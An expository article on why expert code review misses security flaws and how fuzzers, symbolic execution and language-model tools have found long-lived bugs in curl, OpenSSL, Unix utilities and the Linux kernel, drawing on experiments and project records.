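# Security flaws that expert code review missed and fuzzers or AI found

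## What is a missed flaw, and how much does expert code review catch?

To find security flaws before attackers do, developers read each other's code, test it and sometimes pay outside specialists to examine it, but some flaws are still missed. Researchers have therefore built tools that search for flaws automatically. Fuzzers run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for failures. More recently, agents built on language models have begun to read source code and run experiments on it. Both have found flaws in code that experts had checked for decades. How surprising that is depends on how much expert review usually catches, which several groups have tried to measure.

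One much-checked program is curl, a free tool and library for moving data over the internet, which has publicly readable code and an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the project's security record on the blog daniel.haxx.se. He reported in *A curl mountain movie* (2026) that the record listed 206 known vulnerabilities at the end of June 2026, and that one old release, version 7.34.0, contained 101 of them.

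### Bugs, vulnerabilities and oracles

A bug is any error in a program, such as a calendar printing the wrong weekday. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner forbids. For example, a login form might pass whatever a visitor types to the database as a command. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not yet know about, such as one that an attacker has found and kept secret. A confirmed vulnerability normally gets a CVE, a number in a public catalogue, such as CVE-2024-11053 for a flaw that curl's developers fixed in December 2024.

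CVEs are the usual unit for counting flaws, but they give only a rough count. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) points out that one CVE number can cover several related errors. Its example is CVE-2019-10207, which covers missing checks in Linux Bluetooth drivers for several manufacturers' devices.

A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory it should not touch, for example by copying twenty bytes into a sixteen-byte space. Heartbleed, found in an encryption library in 2014, was a flaw of this kind. In a logic flaw, the code runs normally but breaks a rule it was meant to follow. One example is CVE-2026-8932 in curl's library. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes it as a fault in reusing connections that could let someone bypass authentication. The faulty version shipped on 22 March 2001,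 and the fix came in 2026.

The two kinds of flaw need different oracles, an oracle being whatever is used to tell that a run has gone wrong. Memory errors often cause crashes, and a crash can serve as the oracle. Admitting the wrong user doesn't cause a crash, so somebody has to write the rule down as a check or remember it while reading the code. This matters a good deal for curl. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that the project had confirmed in 2026 by November, Stenberg counted 14 that a memory-safe programming language would most likely have prevented, so a rewrite in such a language would have left the other 67.

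### The checks a change passes through

In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised code inspection, a structured process in which colleagues met to go through a program together. Most organisations now use a lighter process, which Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues call modern code review in *Less is More* (2022). A developer submits a change, a tool displays it, and colleagues comment in their own time. Thompson credits the code-hosting site GitHub with making this informal version popular in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (2017).

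Reviewers see only the change, which is usually small. This keeps the work manageable, but a complete vulnerability may need contributions from several separate changes, as *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (2024) notes. Each reviewer can therefore approve a piece that looks harmless.

A unit test calls one function with chosen inputs and compares the result with the answer the programmer expects, so it checks the function only for those inputs. Mature projects rerun their tests whenever the code changes. In November 2024, curl's automated jobs on GitHub used 9.17 days of processor time per day, according to Stenberg's *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024).

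Static analysis tools examine code without running it and flag patterns that often go with errors. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools* tested, on 815 real code changes that had contributed to vulnerabilities, whether such tools could help reviewers. Combining tools caught more flaws, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant, according to the summary in *SeRe* (2026), a paper presenting a collection of security-related review comments. Reviewers who keep dismissing false warnings may pay less attention to later ones.

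Finally, some projects pay outside specialists to audit their code solely for security. An audit can find many flaws at once. The curl project fixed 24 vulnerabilities in 2016, its highest yearly total up to mid-2025, and Stenberg's *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes the peak partly to an audit. Many projects never have one. In *Defying the Odds* (Andreina, Giesen and colleagues, 2024), developers who write programs for the Solana blockchain said that audits were not standard in their work, and one said that an audit sometimes costs more than a breach could.

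### Dating a flaw

Claims that a flaw "survived for twenty years" are based on version control, which stores every change to a program as a commit with an author and a time. Alexopoulos and colleagues define a vulnerability's lifetime as the time from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it. The fix is usually easy to find, but identifying the commit that introduced the vulnerability takes investigation.

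The standard shortcut for finding the commit that introduced a flaw is to work backwards from the fix. *An Empirical Study on Android-related Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes how to list the lines changed by the fixing commit, then use the "blame" function of the version-control system Git to find the commit that last changed each line before the fix. Those earlier commits are suspected of introducing the flaw. This method can point to the wrong commit, because the last change to a line may only have altered its spacing. If the fix only adds a missing check, there may be no faulty line to trace.

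A flaw can also leave the code and return before it is finally fixed. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux flaw, CVE-2017-18174, that entered the code in 2015. A developer removed it about a year later while tidying up, apparently without recognising it as a security problem. New functionality reintroduced it six months after that, and the final fix followed within a month. The researchers count the whole period from 2015 to the final fix, because users on older "stable" versions probably never received the accidental fix.

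Because of these difficulties, they estimated average lifetimes, where errors tend to cancel, instead of trying to date single flaws automatically. They checked the method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had traced by hand, then applied it to 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects. The average lifetime was about four years overall, but roughly two in Chromium, the code base of Google's Chrome browser, and seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. Lifetimes approximately followed an exponential distribution, which means a flaw had about the same chance of being discovered each year, no matter how old it was. Under that distribution, about 8% of flaws last more than ten years if the mean is four years, and 24% do if the mean is seven.

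Cruder methods give similar but less reliable figures. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) also estimated an age of about four years, using the ranges of affected versions in public advisories. It notes that this is probably an overestimate because advisories often list every version before the fix as affected.

Stenberg dates each curl flaw by searching the project's history by hand for the commit that introduced it. In December 2024 the median age at repair was 2,583 days, a little over seven years. These dates can still be wrong. CVE-2024-11053 was first dated at 9,039 days old, a project record, but Stenberg withdrew the claim in January 2025 after more intensive bisecting, which means repeatedly testing the version midway through the remaining range to find the first bad one. The error had entered the code much later. An unusually old age for a single flaw is worth treating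 as provisional until someone has reproduced the flaw in the old version.

### What reviewers find when researchers know the answer

An old flaw can have got past human readers in three ways: nobody read the code, somebody read it for another purpose (such as checking whether a new feature worked), or somebody looked for security flaws and missed this one. The remedy for the first is more reading, for the second asking reviewers to look for security flaws, and for the third a better searcher. Only the third is much evidence of the limits of human skill. A project's records rarely show which one happened. Researchers can tell them apart in experiments, because they know what is in the code and what the reviewers were asked to do.

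Researchers at Berkeley hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and no developer found them all. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation that covers the experiment, reports low effectiveness overall and large differences between reviewers, which neither experience nor education explained. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so part of the difference may have been how willing they were to report a suspected flaw.

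*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested how often reviewers miss flaws because they aren't looking for them, rather than because they lack the skill to find them. The researchers asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. For 80 participants, the code put an employee's ID directly into a database query, so an attacker could write an ID that changed the query, a well-known attack called SQL injection. For the other 66, the code accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could enter a negative number and gain an undeserved benefit. Afterwards the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let everyone who had missed it try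 again.

The 2022 experiment in *Less is More* compared separate groups of reviewers instead of giving reviewers a second look. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered new users. The code contained two planted flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file whenever a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a scrambling function that specialists have long considered broken. One group of 33 received ordinary instructions, and another of 41 heard that the researchers were interested in security.

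Andreina and colleagues gave 35 Solana developers three files, again without mentioning security. One file failed to check that the owner of an account had signed a transaction. Another contained two integer overflows, where a sum grows too large for its storage and wraps around to a small number. The third called an outside program without checking which program it was.

| Experiment | Planted flaw | Found, security not mentioned | Found, told to look for a flaw |
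|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 65 of 80 after a second look |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Unchecked quantity | 14 of 66 | 21 of 66 after a second look |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Password written to a log | 1 of 33 | 19 of 41 |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Broken password scrambling | 7 of 33 | 25 of 41 |
| Andreina and colleagues | Missing signature check | 4 of 35 | not tried |
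| Andreina and colleagues | Integer overflow, either of two | 4 of 35 | not tried |
| Andreina and colleagues | Call to an unchecked program | 2 of 35 | not tried |

One sentence asking reviewers to think about security raised detection of the leaked password from 3% to 46%. The paper's headline figure, that instructed reviewers were "eight times" more likely to find a vulnerability, is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. One participant who had not been looking for security flaws admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Adding a checklist to the instruction made no measurable difference, even when the researchers tailored a short one to the change under review.

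So reviewers miss many flaws because they are focused on something other than security, but even those looking for flaws often miss them. Of the 41 people who knew the review was about security, 22 still missed the leaked password. In the 2021 experiment, 60 of 146 participants never found the flaw in the code they were reviewing, even after the researchers told them there was one.

In the 2021 study, 65% of reviewers caught the SQL injection at first reading, while 21% caught the unchecked quantity. Both flaws come from unchecked input, and the same principle fixes both. Most of those who found the injection said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Reviewers seem to recognise attacks they have already seen much more easily than they work out new ones. Eight of the reviewers who missed the unchecked quantity mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers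 had also planted, for the vulnerability.

Developers' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they would find a flaw. In the Solana study, 25 of the 35 developers felt fairly or completely confident about flaws caused by missing signature checks, but only four found the one in the code they reviewed. Twenty-nine would have released at least one vulnerable file.

### How far the experiments carry

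None of these percentages measures how often experts find flaws in code they know. Braz and colleagues recruited volunteers online and offered a five-dollar donation to charity. The Solana developers had a median age of 23 and a median of one year's experience reviewing Solana programs. While preparing the 2022 experiment, the researchers gave their code to two security engineers, and each found both flaws. Two people are a small sample, but their result is a reason not to treat the table's percentages as the upper limit of human ability.

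In other ways, the experiments made the task easier than real code review. Each change was short, and the screen showed everything a reviewer needed to spot the flaw. Real flaws can depend on code that different people wrote years apart.

Evidence is mixed on whether experience helps reviewers find flaws. Andreina and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the number of flaws a person found and their years of reviewing Solana code, but the test had little statistical power because 28 of the 35 people found none. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often did better, as did people who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

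Field data are consistent with the idea that reviewers usually aren't thinking about security. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) found that fewer than 1% of review comments in OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source projects, concerned security. *SeRe* cites about 1% for Chromium, where reviewers often overlooked memory errors specific to C++. These shares are not miss rates, since most changes contain no vulnerability to comment on. Better evidence comes from what reviewers caught in OpenStack and Qt, where 39% of the security comments concerned race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and another 23% concerned crashes. A reviewer who cares only about whether the program works would also object to both.

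*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) studies code reviews from Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops. According to *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), its data comprise 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 374 that missed one. The researchers assembled the two groups for comparison, so the 58% share that caught a defect is not a success rate for code review in general. Reviews that took longer were more likely to catch the defect, and reviewers were more likely to miss defects in changes spread over many directories.

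A list of CVEs cannot supply the missing rate either. It contains only flaws that got past review, because a flaw that a reviewer catches before release never receives a CVE number. curl's reviewers could have caught thousands of flaws besides the 206 on its list. OWASP's *CRV2 Introduction*, part of a widely used guide from a software security foundation, calls code review "probably the single-most effective technique" for finding flaws early, which could be true even if review misses many of them.

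Weak review does not always lead to weak software. After an experiment in which only two of 35 reviewers noticed a call to an unchecked program, Andreina and colleagues built a tool to find that flaw and ran it on all 6,324 programs then deployed on Solana. It flagged 14. Their favoured explanation is that Anchor, a programming framework behind more than 88% of those programs, performs several of the necessary checks automatically. If they are right, the flaw was rare because developers had few chances to introduce it.

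### Do many eyes make all bugs shallow?

The best-known argument that open code should be safe is the programmer Eric Raymond's maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough readers, every error will be obvious to somebody.

The arithmetic behind it is sound if each reader has an independent chance *p* of spotting a flaw. Then *n* readers spot it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. The result depends on *p* and on whether the chances really are independent. In the 2022 experiment, 19 of the 41 people told to look found the leaked password, and at that rate four readers would find it 92% of the time. Only 1 in 33 found it with ordinary instructions. At that rate ten readers would find it 26% of the time, and matching the four would take about eighty. The 1 in 33 is a shaky estimate because it rests on a single bank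 employee whose company sends out warnings about exactly this mistake. Still, the size of the gap suggests that what readers are looking for matters far more than how many of them there are.

Independence is the weaker assumption, because readers who learned from the same textbooks and review for the same purpose will tend to miss the same flaws. If none of them would recognise a flaw, *p* is zero and more readers won't help find it.

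Studies of real projects fit this fairly well. *SeRe* reports that Thompson and Wagner examined 3,126 open-source projects and found that those with more thorough review had fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference. Projects that review thoroughly are presumably careful in other ways too, so the first finding may overstate the effect of review. Studies disagree on whether more reviewers help. Braz and colleagues cite earlier work that found they do, and a study of Chromium that contradicts it.

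Stenberg, who has worked on curl for most of three decades, has proposed an amendment: "Given enough eyeballs and time, all bugs are shallow". This fits curl, whose flaws typically last seven years, but it is impossible to refute, because every flaw that is eventually found confirms it and the rest are never counted. It also leaves open how closely anyone read the code in the meantime. Projects record who approved a change, but not who read the code in later years or what those readers were looking for. Nobody can therefore say whether the connection flaw of 2001 lasted a quarter of a century because reviewers studied that code and missed it or because hardly anyone went back to look.

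## How does fuzzing work, and what has it found in reviewed code?

A fuzzer can test code that nobody has read for years, because it needs only a way to run the code and a way to detect that something has gone wrong. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) trace the idea to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a dial-up connection and the rain kept adding stray characters to the line. The stray characters were expected, but it was surprising that they crashed programs, including basic parts of the operating system.

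### Random characters as a test

Barton Miller turned this into a class project at the University of Wisconsin in the autumn of 1988. The group wrote a program called fuzz to produce random characters, and another to send them to interactive programs as if somebody were typing. They fed random text to 88 standard utilities, such as editors, compilers and a spelling checker, on seven versions of Unix, though they tested only one program on one of those versions. For ordinary utilities, they used twelve kinds of input, which varied in length (up to 100,000 characters) and in the characters allowed.

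The test for failure was crude. A program failed if it crashed or hung, meaning it stopped responding or ran forever. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, Miller's page on the series of studies, adds that a program can pass without responding sensibly and may even exit quietly.

Even so, between 24% and 33% of the programs failed on each of the six versions that the group tested fully. Among them were vi and emacs, then the most popular text editors. IBM had put its version, AIX, through commercial product testing, but 12 of the 49 programs tried on it still failed, a rate only slightly lower than the next best system's. Miller and his co-authors concluded that random input finds errors that traditional testing does not easily find.

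Most of the errors were simple. One common kind was a loop that copied characters into a fixed space until it reached a particular character, without checking whether the space was full. Ordinary text contains that character early enough that ordinary use never exposes the mistake. A stranger failure came from the string `!o%8f`, which crashed one version of a command shell, the program that reads a user's typed commands. In that shell, an exclamation mark repeats the last command beginning with the text that follows it. No command began with "o%8f", so the shell put that text in an error message and passed the message to a printing function, which treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number that nobody had supplied. The crash came from the way these parts of the shell interacted, since each worked as its programmer expected.

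Not every crash counted in these rates was a vulnerability. If a user crashes an editor by opening a garbled file, no attacker has gained anything. But the same mistakes were dangerous in programs that accept data from strangers. Random input crashed two networking utilities because they called `gets()`, which reads a line of text with no limit on its length. The Internet worm of 1988 had exploited the same function to break into computers.

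Miller and a changing group of colleagues repeated the experiment for three decades.

| Published | System | Command-line programs tested | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Six Unix versions | 49 to 85 on each | 24–33% |
| 1995 | Seven commercial Unix versions | 60 to 80 on each | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Linux | 55 | 9% |
| 1995 | GNU utilities | 47 | 6% |
| 2006 | Mac OS X | 135 | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 74 | 12% |
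| 2020 | macOS | 76 | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 78 | 19% |

*Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) repeated the 1990 study and found that the three systems it could compare with 1990 had improved. Many of the bugs from the first study remained, although the group had published its tools and its list of bugs. The free GNU and Linux programs did much better than the commercial ones. Having many readers may have helped the open code, but the paper also suggests that GNU's programmers may have been better, or that large companies had more software and customers to support.

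*An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* (Miller, Cooksey and Moore, 2006) also tested thirty programs with graphical interfaces, and 22 of them crashed or hung. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2020) reports higher failure rates than the 1995 and 2006 studies, but its test was harder. Its inputs were up to about 100 million characters long, a thousand times the old maximum, and nine programs failed only on inputs larger than any in the earlier studies.

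Several of the bugs appear to date from 1994. One was in ctags, a tool that indexes source code, where two loops a few lines apart copy text into a buffer, a fixed space in memory. Only the second loop checks that there is room. Anybody comparing the two would have seen the difference, yet the bug apparently remained for about 25 years. Nothing suggests that a security specialist ever studied ctags, so the case is better evidence of how long an obvious mistake can last in widely distributed code than of what careful readers miss.

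### Letting the program guide the search

Programs that expect input in a set format may reject purely random data before it gets far into their code. Miller's group ran into this problem in 1995 when they tested programs with windows and menus, which rejected most of the random messages they received. When the researchers made the messages closer to valid, they got deeper into the programs and found more bugs.

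Somebody had to know the format to do that. A coverage-guided fuzzer can work much of it out by trial and error. Coverage is the share of a program's code that a set of inputs causes to run, and the fuzzer uses it as a clue: an input that makes new code run is probably worth developing further. The best-known fuzzer of this type is American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, by Michal Zalewski of Google's security team. The documentation of AFL sets out the loop roughly as follows:

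1. A person supplies one or more seed inputs, such as a small valid picture for a program that displays pictures. AFL puts them in a queue.
2. AFL takes an input from the queue and trims it, removing pieces as long as the program still behaves in the same way.
3. It makes many altered copies, called mutations. The first ones follow a fixed series: flip each bit, add or subtract small numbers, write in values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest number that fits. Later ones are random piles of edits, or two inputs spliced together.
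4. It runs the program on each copy and records which branches the run took, a branch being a point where the code can go one way or another.
5. If a copy caused a step between two points in the code that no earlier input had caused, AFL adds it to the queue. If not, AFL throws it away. Copies that crash the program go into a separate folder for a person to examine.

Then the loop returns to the second step and continues for as long as someone leaves it running.

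The recording has to be very fast. According to *Technical Details*, AFL's original technical notes, which its successor AFL++ now hosts, AFL adds a few instructions at every branch point when it compiles the program and gives each point a random number. When a run moves from one point to another, the added code combines their two numbers to pick a slot in a 64-kilobyte table and adds one to the count there. Because the table records steps between points, AFL can tell a run that went from A to B to C from one that went from A to C to B. It groups the counts into ranges (1, 2, 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on), so it treats a loop that runs twice instead of once as new behaviour but ignores a change from 47 runs to 48.

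The notes describe a test of how much this helps. Zalewski ran AFL on patch, a utility that applies a list of changes to a file, with only a dummy text file as a seed. Processing the seed alone ran 156 blocks of code, which are stretches without branches. Blind mutation reached 228 blocks over a comparable number of runs, and its best input reproduced only the first four bytes of a valid list of changes. With full guidance, AFL reached 1,765 blocks and assembled a list of four separate changes, without being given any information about the format.

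A good seed narrows the gap between blind and guided fuzzing. In a second test, limited to simple edits, the fuzzer started from a valid list of changes that already reached 624 blocks. Blind mutation raised that to 1,101 and AFL to 1,452. AFL found the only crash. The tool's author ran both tests on a single program, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the results fit the idea that guidance matters most when nobody has supplied good examples.

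AFL does all this without any model of what the input means. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a 2026 survey, treats that as the core limitation of this kind of fuzzing. Running a line of code also doesn't prove it correct, as Google acknowledged in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2024).

### Guessing four bytes

A small example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose that a program runs some faulty code only if its input begins with the four bytes "FUZZ":

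```c
if (data[0] == 'F')
    if (data[1] == 'U')
        if (data[2] == 'Z')
            if (data[3] == 'Z')
                faulty_code();
```

A byte can take 256 values, so four bytes have 256⁴ = 2³² combinations, or about 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs 2³² tries on average. At a thousand runs per second, that takes about fifty days.

With coverage feedback and the seed "AAAA", the fuzzer repeatedly changes the first byte. Nearly every attempt fails the first comparison, just as the seed did, so the fuzzer discards it. Eventually it tries "FAAA", which passes the first comparison and reaches the second. No earlier input had done that, so the fuzzer keeps it. It can now start from "FAAA" and needs only one more correct byte to make progress again. Later mutations may change the "F", but the original "FAAA" stays in the queue.

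Each byte takes about 256 random tries, so the whole value takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or one second at the same speed, if every mutation changes the right byte. If the fuzzer also has to pick the position at random in a 100-byte input, the total is about 100,000 tries, which takes less than two minutes.

To guess a value of *n* bytes, a blind fuzzer generally needs about 256ⁿ tries, while a guided one needs about 256 × *n* for each position it has to consider. For an eight-byte value, the blind search would take more than 500 million years, and the guided search would take about two seconds if it were aimed at the right place.

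The advantage depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison. If the code instead checks all four bytes at once, as in `if (value == 0x46555A5A)`, an input with three correct bytes takes the same branch as one with none. The fuzzer can't detect partial matches, so it is back to one chance in 2³². AFL partly solves this with dictionaries, which are lists of meaningful words or values that it inserts whole. A person can supply the list, and AFL can also find such values in its seeds by looking for runs of bytes where changing any byte affects the program's path in the same way.

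### Making hidden errors visible

A fuzzer can run faulty code without detecting the flaw. A program that reads past the end of a block of memory usually gets whatever data lies next to it and keeps running. If it doesn't crash, a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would discard the input.

Sanitizers are compiler features that add checks to a program and stop it as soon as an error occurs. AddressSanitizer, the most widely used one for memory errors, places forbidden zones around each block of memory and checks every read and write against them. If the program touches a forbidden zone or a block it has already freed, it halts and reports where the error occurred.

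The checks slow a program down, which matters because a fuzzer may run it millions of times. Hanno Böck (2015) points out in *How Heartbleed Could've Been Found* that the older tool Valgrind makes a program about twenty times slower, while the developers of Address Sanitizer put its slowdown at about 1.8 times.

Better error detection can expose flaws without any new inputs. In the slides *Improving Security with Fuzzing and Sanitizers*, Böck reports that he built the file-sharing software Samba with Address Sanitizer and ran the project's existing tests, which triggered two memory errors. The tests already reached the faulty code but had passed because nothing crashed.

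Address Sanitizer checks only memory, though, so a fuzzer still needs a written rule to catch a logic flaw.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, the library much of the web relied on to protect its traffic. It is a good test of both reading code and fuzzing because each method found it.

The flaw was in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets two computers confirm that a connection is still alive. One sends a short message, and the other sends the same text back. The message also includes the length of its text, but OpenSSL did not check that number against the actual text. An attacker could send one byte, claim that it was 65,000 bytes long, and get back that byte plus almost 65,000 bytes from nearby in the server's memory. These could include passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL (2014) called the cause "a missing bounds check" and put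 the limit at 64 kilobytes per request, since the length field has only two bytes.

The repair was essentially one comparison, which Kaminsky (2014) prints:

```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
```

The left side adds up the size the message should have: one byte for its type, two for the length field, the stated length of the text, and the minimum 16 bytes of padding. The right side is the size of the message that arrived. If the left side is larger, the repaired code ignores the message.

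Robin Seggelmann, a German developer, wrote the feature. Kobie (2014), in *Heartbleed coder*, reports that the change entered OpenSSL's records on New Year's Eve 2011, after both Seggelmann and a reviewer had missed the error. Users received it with version 1.0.1 in March 2012, and the fix came out on 7 April 2014. Heartbleed had been in the code for about two years and three months, well below OpenSSL's seven-year average.

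Heartbleed is poor evidence that human readers cannot find flaws like it, because few people seem to have read the code after one reviewer missed it. The Register (2014) suggested that perhaps only Seggelmann and Stephen Henson, the OpenSSL developer who accepted the faulty code, had studied it. The code was part of a library of 429,699 lines. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, writes that "no one took the time to review the code after its release", though thousands of large companies relied on it.

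A human reader, Neel Mehta of Google's security team, found Heartbleed first. ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files* quotes him as saying he was auditing OpenSSL "line by line", after serious flaws were found in two other pieces of encryption software earlier in 2014. ForAllSecure nevertheless describes both of the bug's discoverers as fuzzing organisations, which doesn't fit Mehta's account. Schneier dates the discovery to about 21 March 2014 and Mehta's report to OpenSSL to 1 April.

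The Finnish testing firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed independently on 3 April and reported it the same day to Finland's national cyber security centre, as Jussi Eronen (2014) of that centre confirmed on a security mailing list. Its engineers were using a fuzzer built for the protocol. Codenomicon's research chief told eWEEK that they had been improving a feature that tests for weaknesses in integrity, privacy or safety. That feature may have helped, because a server that leaks its memory keeps running, so a fuzzer that only checks for crashes would probably have missed the flaw. A feature that tests for privacy breaches could detect a reply far longer than it should be.

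Two discoveries within two weeks look suspicious after more than two years without any, and Schneier calls the timing an odd coincidence. Mehta says the earlier flaws had drawn attention to this type of software, which could explain part of the timing. There is no sign that those flaws also prompted Codenomicon's discovery.

### Could a general fuzzer have found it?

Codenomicon built knowledge of the protocol into its fuzzer. A year later, Böck tested whether AFL, which had no such knowledge, could also have found Heartbleed. He used OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable version, and tried not to use what he knew about the flaw.

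AFL could supply input only through files, but OpenSSL exchanges messages over a network. So Böck wrote a small program that ran two copies of OpenSSL and passed messages between them in memory, as if one were a browser and the other a website. The program could replace any of the opening messages with the contents of a file. A program like this, called a harness, feeds generated inputs to the code under test and so determines which code a fuzzer can reach. Böck gave AFL the first message of a normal exchange as its seed, turned on Address Sanitizer, and started fuzzing.

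The first crash came after about six hours on his one test machine. AddressSanitizer reported that the function `tls1_process_heartbeat` had tried to read 32,768 bytes and had read past the end of its block of memory, which was the Heartbleed bug. Kostya Serebryany, who works on fuzzing at Google, then repeated the result faster with another fuzzer.

Böck admits that a flaw is easier to find when you know it exists. He knew which version to test and that the opening exchange of messages was a good place to look, though a tester without that knowledge might well have started there too. A larger problem is that hardly anyone had heard of AFL in early 2014, although it existed, and Böck remembers failing to get an earlier version to work with Address Sanitizer. He concludes that AFL probably could not have found Heartbleed in any straightforward way at the time. So the experiment shows what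 a free, general tool could do in 2015, and it would be unfair to say that OpenSSL's developers had ignored an easy test.

Commercial vendors had long claimed that their tools could have caught such flaws, and Zalewski used to ask why they hadn't. In a reply on the same mailing list, signed mz (2015), he asked the same about AFL: "Was it too counterintuitive to set this up?" Most of Böck's work had gone into the harness, and once that existed, the search took an afternoon of computer time.

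### Fuzzing all the time

Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to take over part of that work. The maintainers of an open-source project write the harnesses or accept them from volunteers. Google supplies the computers, runs the fuzzers continuously on the project's latest code, and reports what they find.

Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects in its first five months, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. It was then running 10 trillion test inputs a day. As of May 2025, Google's public description of the project listed more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Google's most recent statement, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), gives a less exact total of "tens of thousands of bugs" since the launch. Kilian and Ingram also point out that each bug found makes more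 work for the maintainers, who have to write the fix and keep the harnesses working.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has its own fuzzer, syzkaller. Programs ask a kernel for services, such as opening a file or sending data, through system calls. Syzkaller generates sequences of these calls and uses coverage to decide which ones to develop further, much as AFL does with files. A companion system, syzbot, continually builds new versions of the kernel, runs syzkaller on them and emails the results to the developers. Syzbot has reported more than 13,500 bugs since 2017, or more than four a day, according to *Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference.

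The kernel immediately rejects most random sequences of calls, the same problem Miller's random messages had. People therefore write descriptions of what each call expects, and syzkaller fills in the details. For the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, the syzbot team also replaced random processor instructions with ready-made commands. A mutation can change a command's parameters, but the command still makes sense, so the fuzzer reaches features that random instructions would almost never set up correctly. The team has also begun running syzkaller on proposed changes still under discussion, so reviewers can see its findings before they accept the code.

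Most of the kernel bugs on syzbot's list were in code that maintainers had already reviewed and accepted. The bugs were not necessarily hard to see, because a system that tests each new version will catch many errors within days, before another reader has had much reason to look. The totals also mix serious vulnerabilities with harmless crashes. About a quarter of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found in its first months had possible security consequences, and the share in 2025 was similar if Google's count of bugs includes the vulnerabilities.

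Continuous fuzzing still depends on having a harness for the right code. Heartbleed had given OpenSSL's developers every reason to be careful, but in 2024 OSS-Fuzz found a memory-safety flaw about twenty years old in their code, using a harness written by a language model. Google told The Hacker News that the existing harnesses, all written by people, could not have found it.

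## How far does automated search reach beyond the developers' own tests?

If a project's own test suite is poor, a fuzzer may find bugs only because nobody had tested for them. Programs with unusually thorough suites are more informative, and researchers have run automated searches on several, including the basic Unix commands, C compilers and the database engine SQLite.

### Calculating inputs instead of guessing them

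GNU Coreutils is a set of 89 basic commands, such as `ls`, which lists files. GNU's utilities had the lowest failure rate in Miller's 1995 study, and by 2008 the Coreutils developers had been adding to their tests for fifteen years. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) called Coreutils arguably the most heavily tested open-source programs. They checked all 89 commands with KLEE, a tool that calculates which inputs would cause an error.

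The technique is called symbolic execution. The tool runs a program on an unknown value instead of a particular number, and it records what must be true of that value for the run to get as far as it has. This invented function shows how it works:

```c
int f(int x) {
    if (x < 0) x = -x;
    if (x > 1000) return 5000 / (x - 4321);
    return x;
}
```

A tester might try −5 and 2,000. Those two inputs run every line and take each branch both ways, and nothing goes wrong. But the function crashes if it ever divides by zero. KLEE would find the crash roughly like this:

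1. It calls the input *a* and assumes nothing about it.
2. At the first `if`, *a* could be negative or not, so KLEE follows both paths. On one, *a* < 0 and x becomes −*a*. On the other, *a* ≥ 0 and x stays equal to *a*.
3. Each path splits again at the second `if`, depending on whether x is greater than 1,000.
4. Before the division, KLEE checks whether the divisor could be zero. On the path where *a* was not negative, that requires *a* ≥ 0, *a* > 1000 and *a* − 4321 = 0 all at once. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values meeting a set of conditions, returns *a* = 4321.
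5. KLEE saves 4321 as a test case, which anyone can run on the ordinary program to confirm the crash. The negative path gives −4321 in the same way.

Only two of the 2³² possible inputs crash this function, so random guessing would take about two billion tries on average. Coverage feedback would not help, because 4,320 takes the same branches as 4,321.

The drawback is that the number of paths can double with each `if` statement, so two give four paths and thirty could give a billion. Even on these small commands, KLEE's peak number of unfinished paths averaged more than 51,000.

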